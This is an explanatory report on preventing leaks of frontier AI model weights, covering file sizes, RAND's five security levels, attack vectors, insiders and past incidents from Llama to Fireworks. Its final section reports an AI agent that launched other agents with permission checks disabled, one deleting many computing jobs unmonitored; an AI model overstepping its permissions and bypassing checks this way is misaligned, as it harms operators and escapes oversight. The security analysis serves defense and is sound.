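# Can leaks of frontier AI model weights be prevented, and what would security cost in research productivity?

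## What are model weights, and what counts as a leak?

A large AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Developers produce these numbers through a long and expensive computation called training. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable computers can run the model. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Their developers mostly keep the weights on guarded servers and sell access to the outputs. Other developers release open-weight models, whose files anyone may download.

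Companies at first guarded model weights as trade secrets. As concern grew about what future models might do in fields such as hacking and biology, protecting the weights from theft also became a matter of public interest. In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a policy that matched safety measures, including security, to a model's risks. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study by a nonprofit American research organization, drew on interviews with 32 experts, most from government, the security industry and AI companies. It focused on weights partly because they embody everything that went into making a model, and partly because they are easier to guard than a design an engineer can remember.

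### From training to a file

A frontier AI model is a neural network, a program that works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a grid of weights W, adds a smaller set of learned numbers b (the biases) and applies a simple fixed function f. The output, y = f(Wx + b), goes to the next layer. Language models also contain other operations, but most of what they have learned is stored in grids like W. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible next token.

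At the start, the weights are random and the model's predictions are useless. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text and measures the error in its predictions. It then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have reduced the error, and moves each weight a little in that direction. It repeats this process across trillions of tokens.

Much of the money spent on training goes to that repetition, while a copy of the finished weights costs about as much as the drive that stores it. RAND cites older reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *The classified frontier*, an April 2026 essay from the newsletter Exponential View, puts current training runs in the billions. The cost of a single run also understates the investment behind it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported $5.6 million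 for the final run of its V3 model, but that sum left out all the earlier research. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites analysts who estimate the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million.

A thief skips the training but still needs computing power to run the model. Running a model is much cheaper than training one. RAND estimated in 2024 that it cost under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief also needs the model's architecture, meaning how many layers it has, how large they are and how they connect. Many employees must know this small piece of information, and RAND adds that an engineer might infer it from the structure of the weights. Somebody also has to write or adapt the software that spreads a very large model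 over many chips, but engineers who already run open-weight models routinely do similar work.

### How large the file is

A model's size in bytes is its number of parameters (the learned weights and biases) times the bytes each one takes up. Developers commonly store each parameter at 16 bits, or two bytes. A model with 65 billion parameters, the size of the largest in the Llama family that leaked from Meta in 2023, therefore takes up 130 GB. Engineers can also round each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, in a step called quantization. This shrinks the same model to about 33 GB, usually with a modest loss of quality.

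| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 billion | 130 GB | 65 GB | 32.5 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 1 TB | 0.5 TB |
| 10 trillion | 20 TB | 10 TB | 5 TB |

The leading American companies do not publish the parameter counts of their best models. RAND wrote in 2024 that frontier weights reached terabytes and would grow substantially, so the trillion-parameter row is a reasonable guide to their size and the last row allows for that growth.

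Shops now sell thumb drives that hold one or two terabytes and pocket-sized solid-state drives that hold four or eight. A trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter fits easily on a one-terabyte thumb drive. At 16 bits it would fill a two-terabyte thumb drive but fit easily on a portable solid-state drive. A ten-trillion-parameter model would fit on a handful of these portable drives, or on a fraction of one large data-center drive. Storage capacity therefore wouldn't prevent someone from carrying a frontier model out of the building in a pocket, as people often imagine. Because copying leaves the original in place, the owner may not notice the theft.

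At a company with reasonable security, the weights sit on servers rather than on a laptop with a free port, and most people who use the model don't need to read the file. Copying two terabytes takes about 33 minutes on a drive that writes a gigabyte per second, and five and a half hours on a cheap thumb drive that writes a tenth as fast. The file's size helps the defender a little, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to spot than a transfer of a few pages of code. A thief may not need a drive, though, since files can also be sent out over a network.

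To run a stolen model at a useful speed, a thief needs enough chips to hold it in their fast memory. An Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip, has 80 GB of it, so a 2 TB model needs at least 25 H100s, while the 0.5 TB version fits in a single server with eight. Many companies could rent that much hardware. A government that wanted to run thousands of copies at once would need a data center, so the stolen file is more useful to a thief who already has one.

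### A frontier model carried by hand

The best-known case of model weights being carried in luggage was authorized. In May 2025, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico with an armed escort and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. The weights were to be installed on a supercomputer called Venado. Joshua Keating, who wrote the article, visited the laboratory in January 2026 and does not say who described the delivery to him.

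OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would deploy "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that August that o3 was running on the machine, which had moved to a classified network earlier in the year. Neither institution describes how the model got there, so Vox is the only source for the briefcases and guards.

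The reason for carrying the files in by hand is also less clear than it seems. *The classified frontier* says it was done because Venado was on a classified, air-gapped network, one with no physical connection to outside networks. That explanation fits the dates poorly, because Vox reports that the move to the secure network came in August, three months after the delivery. But the Vox article also describes the laboratory's computers as a closed system with no link to the wider internet, which may have been enough reason to deliver the files by hand.

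Either way, people carried the weights of o3, a leading model at the time, by hand in briefcases. OpenAI has not published o3's size, so outsiders cannot check this account against the arithmetic above. The people who packed the drives had permission to copy the file, so the episode is little evidence of how hard a theft would be. The transfer put a copy at a second site, guarded by another organization. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways thieves can reach weights, though a nuclear weapons laboratory is presumably one of the safer places to keep one.

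### Kinds of leak

Here, a leak means that weights become available to people not meant to have them, whether through publication, carelessness or theft. People often use the word for other losses too, and these differ in what the recipient can do next.

In a public leak, the model's weights appear where anyone can download them. RAND counted at least one such case, and arguably two, among the most capable models of their time. After a public leak, the company and everyone else at least know what was leaked.

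Secret theft leaves no such trace, because a state or rival company that steals weights has good reason to keep quiet, both to protect its access and to keep the advantage to itself. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. A small number of publicly known thefts of frontier weights is therefore weak evidence that few have happened.

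Stealing source code or internal documents, or overhearing conversations, is different from leaking weights because none of these gives the taker a model to run. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 over a recording device hidden behind a television in an executive conference room. The complaint describes the room as a venue for meetings on confidential technical, commercial and strategic matters. OpenAI says it lost no model weights, source code or customer data. The engineer has entered no reported plea and is presumed innocent, prosecutors have not alleged that a foreign government directed him, and nobody has said publicly what the device captured. A microphone could have picked up plans or know-how, but not a terabyte of weights.

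This know-how includes what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. Some can be explained in a few sentences. A thief who steals weights has a working model immediately, whereas an insight is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to act on it, though it may remain useful through several generations of models. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make the model.

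Distillation is when a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs. It requires no access to the weights file, so even perfect protection of the file would not prevent it. RAND includes distillation among the threats to weights because the resulting model can mimic the original, but this report does not count it as a leak.

A leak of weights is also permanent, unlike many other security failures. A company can make stolen passwords useless by changing them, but it cannot alter or recall a stolen copy of its weights, which will still work after the company trains a better model. Even if a court ordered the holder to delete the copy, nobody could be sure that no other copy remained.

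Most of the company's safeguards also stay behind when weights leak. When customers use a frontier model through a website or app, separate software on the company's servers can screen requests and answers, log suspicious activity and close accounts. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and the weights retain that training, but whoever has the file can train much of it out again at small cost. RAND concludes that someone with the weights and enough computing power could readily abuse a model "without restrictions or monitoring".

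### The five security levels

How secure a company's weights are depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND sorts attacks by the attackers' resources and skill into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attacks it is meant to stop | Typical attackers | Some of what the level adds |
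|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | Access controls, multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Individual professionals, capable groups on low-priority jobs | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, guarded data centers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that hinders copying, approval by several people, two independent security layers |
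| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Intelligence agencies, state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on output rate, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the top such institutions (OC5) | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they rank highest | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

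Confidential computing, in the SL4 row, uses hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory while in use, so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Insiders are employees, contractors or partners whose legitimate access could be used to steal weights, and they come into the scale only at SL3. A company at SL2 may meet every requirement of an ordinary security audit and still have no effective defense against theft by its own staff. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

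The classes describe operations, not countries. The same intelligence agency may run more than a hundred OC4 operations in a year and reserve OC5 operations for a few targets, so whether a company needs SL4 or SL5 depends partly on how badly a government wants its model. The definition of SL5 also offers less assurance than those of the levels just below it. An SL3 or SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system is one that someone "could plausibly" claim can do so. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable.

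The levels rest entirely on expert judgment, and nobody has tested them against real attackers of each class. The people RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scale is more useful as a shared vocabulary than as a measurement, and RAND says it is neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

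Whether a company can stop leaks is a separate question from how much money the defense takes and how much it slows research. The first question has no single answer, because a defense that holds against criminals for a year may fail against a state over five. On the second, RAND found that expense and effort rise steeply with each security level, and that SL4 demands far more sacrifice of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. But stronger security does not always mean more expense or slower research. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND thought well-designed software that lets researchers work with a model without being able to copy it would ease much of that conflict.

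## What have past leaks shown, from Llama to Midjourney?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a closed frontier model's weights, meaning weights that the developer does not share. The known weight leaks involve a model that Meta had already sent to outside researchers, one that a customer's employee posted online, and one that intruders took from a small company. Other well-known incidents, including the one at Midjourney, exposed documents or code instead.

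### Llama

Meta announced Llama in February 2023 as a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta said the 13-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on many tests, and it ran on a single data-center chip that anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta sent a download link to those it approved, case by case, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. It is unclear how strictly Meta screened applicants. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* cites numerous Reddit comments that Meta asked few questions, but that is hearsay.

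On March 3, a week after Meta began taking applications, someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Each person who downloads a torrent also passes pieces of it to others, so no single server holds the only copy. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* quotes engineer Matthew Di Ferrante, who compared the files with Meta's official ones and found they matched. Meta would not discuss whether the files were genuine or where they came from. It conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended how it released the model.

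Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who helped spread the files, described the leak in an interview with The Verge and posted the transcript on GitHub under the username shawwn. He had started downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. Among the files that had already arrived, he found the download link Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. The link still worked, so Presser downloaded the models from Meta's own servers at 220 MB per second and was trying them out within about half an hour. That timing is plausible, since the four models total about 236 GB at two bytes per parameter and would take about 18 minutes to download at that speed.

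Presser publicized the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He then copied the files to a storage service that charges nothing for outgoing data, and the new copy was online 90 minutes later. He said an ordinary provider could have charged him thousands of dollars in transfer fees for a popular download of that size. He assumed thousands of people used his copy, but he gave no count.

Presser doubted that the leaker worked at Meta. He thought the company could identify the person by checking the link in the torrent against its list of approved applicants. That might have helped Meta punish somebody, but it could not have undone the leak. Later that month Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice, and GitHub took down Presser's download script, but copies of the weights kept circulating.

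The first people to try the leaked model thought it was poor. Presser blamed the default settings in Meta's sample code, which made the model ramble and repeat itself. He changed a few of them and judged the results close to GPT-3's. These early users had lacked some know-how, but Presser, an enthusiast, supplied it within days. Hardware was a bigger obstacle for the largest version. Stella Biderman, who directs the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own computers that could run it.

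On June 6, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In the letter, which Hawley's office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known Llama would spread. They asked how many researchers the company had approved, by what criteria, and whether it had sent takedown notices. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use Llama through an online service that returned only outputs, or on computers Meta controlled.

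Either arrangement would probably have prevented this leak, because outsiders would have had no file to post. It would also have restricted the research, as the senators acknowledged when they wrote that access to the full model allows kinds of testing and joint development that closed systems do not permit as readily.

The damage from the leak is hard to establish. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, predicted a flood of personalized spam and phishing. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied that people had long forecast a wave of malicious use without documenting any cases. Three months later the senators showed that Llama would write a scam letter that ChatGPT refused to write. But their examples of actual use were mild: automated conversations on the dating app Tinder, and a Stanford chatbot that gave wrong answers before its makers took it down. This is some evidence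 that the leak of a 2023 model did little immediate harm, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a model that can break into computer networks leaked.

After the leak, Meta opened its models further instead of guarding them more closely. In July 2023 it published Llama 2 for anyone to download, under a license that allowed most commercial uses, and it released later Llama models similarly. The senators had already noted that Meta's chief AI scientist called open models key to its commercial success. The Llama leak is therefore a poor test of whether a company can keep its weights secret, since Meta had shared them widely and soon gave their successor away.

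### What left Midjourney

The documented incident at Midjourney, a company that sells an AI image generator, involved lists of artists' names and some chat messages. No public report describes a leak of Midjourney's weights, though people sometimes cite it alongside Llama as an example of a leaked model.

On December 31, 2023, the artist Jon Lam posted screenshots of a conversation among Midjourney's developers. According to Hyperallergic's *Database of Artists Used to Train AI Leaks to the Public*, the developers discussed gathering artists' names from Wikipedia and a trading card game, and one warned the company's chief executive, David Holz, about a possible copyright problem. A spreadsheet titled "Midjourney Style List", with more than 16,000 artists' names, was circulating at about the same time. Its owners soon closed access to it, but part of it remained on the Internet Archive.

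Smithsonian Magazine's *Viral Lists Reveal Artists Whose Work May Have Trained an A.I* distinguishes a list of 4,700 names, which artists suing Midjourney had filed in court that November, from the larger spreadsheet, which reportedly held some 16,000 "proposed additions". Part of this material may not count as a leak, because according to the court papers, Holz himself had posted a list on the chat service Discord in February 2022 to show users which names they could put in their prompts.

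The lists mattered to the artists because they were relevant to whether Midjourney had used their work without permission, but no one could use them to run the model.

Openjourney, a free model with a similar name, may have added to the confusion. The Decoder's *Openjourney is Stable Diffusion trained with Midjourney images* reports that Openjourney's makers imitated Midjourney by training Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, on images generated by Midjourney. This is a form of distillation, not a leak of weights. The *Midjourney API* page of Apiframe, a company that provides outside access to Midjourney, still describes the model as closed and offers no weights.

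Of the two usual examples, only Llama is a case where model weights are known to have leaked, and Meta had already shared those weights outside the company. Citing Midjourney alongside it wrongly suggests that weights also leaked from a company that had not shared them. Midjourney's weights may have been stolen without anyone saying so, but the artist lists are not evidence of that.

### Two smaller developers that lost weights

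NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-written stories and AI-generated pictures, is a better example of a break-in. Its owner, Anlatan, announced that intruders had entered its GitHub account and other code stores on October 6, 2022, a few days after it launched an image generator. The image model soon circulated as a torrent. In a later copyright notice to GitHub, Anlatan complained that it had caught the same user twice "distributing our model and development code".

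Anlatan had not given NovelAI's weights to researchers or customers, so this case is closer than Llama to the theft that frontier companies fear. But the stolen model was not at the frontier. Anlatan was a small company founded in 2021, and it had built the model by further training Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public. The public learned of the theft partly because the files appeared online, which a spy would have avoided.

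A model from the French company Mistral leaked through a customer. Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed how well it performed and guessed that it came from Mistral. VentureBeat reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this within days and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers".

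Mensch called the leaked model an old one that Mistral had distributed "quite openly". The company had retrained it from Llama 2 to start work quickly with a few selected customers. Still, The Decoder reports that it matched or beat the best model Mistral had published in most early tests, and that in one it beat every language model except GPT-4. Someone had quantized the leaked copy, which would take up only about 35 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

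Mistral had put a watermark in the copy, a hidden mark that can help trace a file's source, but Mensch did not say whether it had led the company to the employee. He left a comment under the files on Hugging Face suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and did not demand that the site remove them. Mistral seems to have cared little about losing this particular model. Still, the model leaked even though far fewer people had the file than Meta had probably approved for Llama.

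### Exposures at Anthropic and Fireworks

Anthropic made two public mistakes in one week of March 2026, neither involving model weights. On March 26, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had left unpublished material where anyone could find it. Quartz adds that a researcher counted nearly 3,000 such files connected with Anthropic's blog. They included a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. Anthropic blamed a configuration error in an outside tool for managing web content, and closed access after Fortune contacted it. It then told the magazine that it was developing the model and that some customers were already trying it (Fortune, 2026).

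Days later Anthropic released an update to Claude Code, its programming tool, that mistakenly included a debugging file. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage containing the tool's full source code in nearly 2,000 files. Copies appeared on GitHub within hours. Anthropic withdrew the package, but by then programmers had copied the code more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Anthropic called the incident "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach".

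Claude Code runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to a model on remote servers. Its source code reveals how the tool works, including features that Anthropic had not announced, but nobody can run the Claude model with it. NDTV states that the leak did not include model weights. Some coverage blurs the difference between weight theft and other incidents. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, groups the source code leak with Anthropic's complaint that Chinese firms had used networks of accounts to extract Claude's abilities, and its title calls that extraction model theft, although it was distillation.

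These mistakes are weak evidence about how well Anthropic guards its weights. They show that people at a leading developer make configuration errors, sometimes repeatedly. BeyondMachines cites outside analysts who found that an earlier version of Claude Code had exposed its source in the same way in February 2025. Keeping weights secure also depends on people setting up storage and permissions correctly. But websites and software packages are meant to send files to the public, and the servers that hold weights are not. Developers would also be much more likely to notice two terabytes added to an update by mistake than an extra 60 MB file.

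In a more recent case, Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that intruders in the first breach used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. Fireworks said the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts. Secrets here are the digital keys that let people and programs into a system.

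Fireworks has not explained what an incomplete model is, but the phrase could mean a model still in training or a fragment of a finished one. Fireworks' customers include the software companies Notion and Cursor. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, quotes Notion as saying that it used Fireworks partly to run open-weight models, which anyone can download. The affected models may have included some that customers had trained further. The breaches show that criminals can get into places where companies keep model files, though they are not a confirmed theft of a closed frontier model.

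| Case | Who had access | Route | What left | How fast it spread | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | The company | Break-in at its code stores | Image model weights and code | Torrent soon after the break-in | Announced the breach, sent copyright notices |
| Llama, March 2023 | Approved outside researchers | A recipient posted the files | Weights of four language models | Fast copies within a weekend | Shut off one link, sent copyright notices, published later models |
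| Midjourney, December 2023 | Developers and Discord users | Chat posts, a court filing, an open spreadsheet | Artists' names and chat messages | Widely shared within days | Closed the spreadsheet |
| Mistral, January 2024 | The company and a few customers | A customer's employee posted the files | Weights of an older language model | On 4chan the same day | Confirmed the leak, asked for credit |
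| Anthropic drafts, March 2026 | Anyone who found the files | Configuration error | Nearly 3,000 unpublished files | Press report the same day | Closed access, confirmed the model |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Anyone who downloaded the update | Packaging error | Source code of a tool | On GitHub within hours | Withdrew the package |
| Fireworks, October 2026 | The company and its customers | Misused credentials, then a breached cloud provider | Customer data and "incomplete models" | No known publication | Hired investigators, notified customers and police |

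In most of these cases the company responded quickly, but it did not recover every copy in any of the public ones. Meta disabled a link in less than two hours, but Presser had already saved the files. A response within hours can limit how much data leaves during a slow transfer, but it is too late once a complete copy is somewhere else.

### What the record can prove

The Llama leak is weak evidence about the risk to a company that keeps its weights on its own servers. Meta gave complete copies to many people outside its control, and only one of them had to break the rules for the model to leak. Meta has not said how often recipients misbehave, but suppose, for illustration, that each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the file on. The chance that at least one of n recipients does so is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% for 100 recipients and 63% for 1,000. A leak from a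 large group is therefore poor evidence that a small group will leak.

The case is still relevant to closed developers, because they also give copies to outsiders, as OpenAI did when it sent o3 to Los Alamos. Mistral's leak shows that sharing a model with only a handful of customers can lead to a leak if one of them has a careless or disloyal employee and the file is easy to copy. The number of people who can make a copy matters in both cases, and a closed company can keep that number much lower than Meta did without reducing the number who use the model.

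The absence of public leaks from the leading closed developers is better evidence. If someone posted the weights of a current Claude, GPT or Gemini model, thousands of people would try to run it, and the company could hardly keep the leak quiet. No such post has appeared, which suggests that these companies' ordinary defenses have been good enough to stop careless releases and publicity-seeking insiders, or that few people have tried.

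Since the Llama leak, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have together gone only about twelve company-years without a public leak. If each had a 22% chance of a public leak every year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore rules out only annual rates above about 22% per company. The real rate is probably far lower, but that belief has to come from knowledge of the companies' defenses. Future risk may also differ, because the models are worth more to a thief and attackers now have capable AI to help them.

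The same lack of public reports is much weaker evidence against secret theft. Suppose an observer initially gives even odds that someone has secretly taken a frontier model's weights. Let d be the chance that such a theft would have become public by now. The public record is certain to be empty if there was no theft, and is empty with probability 1 − d if there was one. After seeing an empty record, the observer uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of a theft from 1/2 to (1 − d) / (2 − d).

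If thefts nearly always come to light, with d at 0.9, the observer's estimate falls from 50% to 9%. If they rarely do, with d at 0.1, it falls only to 47%. The account RAND's interviewees gave of unpublicized state attacks suggests the lower value, but outsiders cannot check it, and it covers all kinds of targets, not only AI companies. It also doesn't show that a theft has occurred. The starting figure of 50% is an assumption, and if d is low, the lack of publicly known thefts barely changes it.

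A state that secretly stole a model could reveal the theft by using the model in public, but it would have little reason to. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia could not make money selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. A government could instead run the model privately for hacking, intelligence work or its own AI research, where outsiders would not see the outputs.

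Victims are more likely to find out about thefts by criminals, since extortion requires telling the victim. But criminals who want to use a frontier model can hijack an account more easily than they can steal the weights. Greig describes a growing trade in hijacked accounts, in which thieves run models through a company's paid access and leave it with the bill. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. A criminal with such an account needs neither the weights nor a data center, so the lack of known weight thefts by criminals may be due as much to weak motives as to strong defenses.

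Even thefts that become public take time to surface. Fireworks discovered its first breach on October 6, 2026, and told the public on November 9 that models were among the things affected. Notion heard about the incident on November 2 but did not learn until November 6 that intruders might have reached its customers' data. These delays occurred even though outside investigators were involved and the criminal group had left traces. A careful intruder could stay undiscovered for much longer, so the record is least complete for the most recent models, which are also the most valuable to steal.

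## How could weights be taken, and how well are they guarded now?

RAND's 2024 study lists 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get closer to a frontier model's weights, and sorts them into nine classes. They range from guessing a password to seizing the building with soldiers. RAND normally included a vector only if there was a documented case of attackers using it against a real computer system. It made a few exceptions, either because most of the experts who commented thought the method would probably work soon or because several said they knew of cases that were still secret.

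RAND estimated each vector's chance of success for five classes of attacker, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). Scores run from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%) in steps of 20 percentage points. The table below condenses RAND's table by showing only the highest score for any vector in each category.

| Class | Vectors | What it includes | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
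|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 4 | Out-of-date software, flaws the maker doesn't know about | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Stolen credentials | 4 | Tricking staff, cracked or exposed passwords | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacks on the access system | 4 | Weak encryption, hidden backdoors | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ways around the main defenses | 3 | Wrong settings, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
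| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine learning software, distillation | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Hard-to-reach data and networks | 3 | Crossing air gaps, wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical access | 7 | Planted devices, break-ins, military takeover | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Supply chain | 3 | Equipment, outside code, vendors | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| People | 5 | Bribes, extortion, spies who apply for jobs | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

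Of the 38 attack vectors, the number with at least a 60% chance of success depends on the attacker. It is zero for amateurs, two for a professional working alone (exploiting out-of-date software and tricking people), 13 for criminal syndicates and insiders, 18 for a standard operation by an intelligence agency, and 29 for a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

### What the scores measure

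The scores are expert judgments. Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, 14 worked at frontier AI companies, 12 worked in government or commercial information security, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organizations. Only two specialized in insider threats. The experts gave estimates, commented on RAND's drafts over several rounds, and then discussed the scores at in-person workshops. RAND settled on what it calls a "center of mass" of their opinions, because some gave only ranges or comments that it couldn't average. It overruled anyone who called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

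Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. An unchallenged score may therefore mean that the experts agreed with it, or that none of them knew enough to dispute it. They agreed fairly closely about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but much less about physical access, suppliers, human spying and the abilities of states, so the scores are least reliable for the attackers that worry governments most. One of these less reliable scores is the 4 for an armed break-in by a top-priority state operation, which implies at least a 60% chance of success.

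Even a reliable score does not measure the chance that somebody steals the weights. RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company with only widely available protections, roughly SL1. It counted an attack as a success if it directly helped the attacker get closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. Each score also describes the most capable attacker in its class. A score of 5 for tricking staff therefore does not mean that a criminal group has an 80% chance of stealing a frontier model's weights from a well-defended company.

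RAND also gives reasons to think the scores are too low. States probably have methods that outside experts don't know about, and most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Estimates of attack costs can also mislead. A flaw in a popular browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but an intelligence agency that already has a stock of such flaws pays much less for each additional use.

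RAND assigned each defense to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack vector it blocks. Bribery scores 1 for the lone professionals of OC2 and 4 for OC3, so protection against corrupt staff starts at SL3. This rule leaves some risk uncovered, because a score of 1 can mean a chance of success as high as 20%, and more than one group may try.

### Why a single gap matters

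A defender has to cover every route because an attacker needs only one that works. If a company faces n routes and its defenses on each fail independently with probability q, the chance that at least one route is open is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With 38 routes and a 5% chance of failure on each, that is about 86%. If the chance of failure on each is cut to 1%, it is still about 32%.

Spending on one class of defense also does little to strengthen the others. Better encryption doesn't stop theft by an employee who has permission to read the file, and vetting job applicants thoroughly doesn't fix a misconfigured storage server. RAND points out that American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

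But this arithmetic overstates the defender's disadvantage, because an attacker rarely reaches the weights in one step. Someone who tricks an employee into giving up a password may still need to reach another network, obtain wider permissions, find the weights and move terabytes of data without setting off an alarm. If a theft takes five steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the whole chain works only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Each step also gives the defender a chance to catch the intruder, and trying all 38 routes would create activity the defender could detect.

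This is why RAND's SL3 requires two independent layers of security. If each layer fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, both fail together one time in a hundred. The failures often aren't independent, because a single administrator's account may open both layers, or both may run the same flawed software.

A company can remove some routes to the weights altogether by deleting spare copies, shutting down unused services, and replacing general-purpose tools with ones that can do only a few things. RAND treats this as the main theme of SL3 and quotes Mark Dowd, who said that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", meaning that any exposed part will eventually turn out to have a flaw. Many remote routes end with the weights leaving through the data center's outgoing connection, so a defense there works against attackers who got in by different methods.

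### Insiders and suppliers

Insiders are hard to stop because researchers need access to a model to work on it. Ordinary security tools are designed to detect unauthorized users, so they can miss an insider who has permission to be on the system. A researcher who loads a large model at midnight may be stealing it or working to meet a deadline. Software updates also can't remove the risk that someone who was loyal when hired will later have debts, a grievance or a relative whom a foreign government can threaten.

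RAND scores both bribery and extortion 4 for OC3 attackers, the same as finding a previously unknown software flaw. It scores planting a spy among job applicants only 1 for those attackers, but 3 for a standard state operation and 5 for a top-priority one. The experts came to agree that insiders were a significant risk and deserved significant effort, though they disagreed about much else.

SL3's main defenses against insiders (fewer people with access, software that hinders copying, and approval by several people) also help against outsiders who have taken over an employee's account, because the activity on the server looks similar in both cases. These defenses work less well when two employees cooperate, and insiders also maintain the software that enforces the rules.

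AI agents are now another kind of insider. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the new agents, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs disappeared.

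Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. Nobody took any weights, and this kind of monitoring is mainly meant to catch misbehaving AI, not thieves. But the episode shows that software with an employee's permissions can act on a sensitive system at a leading developer without anyone watching.

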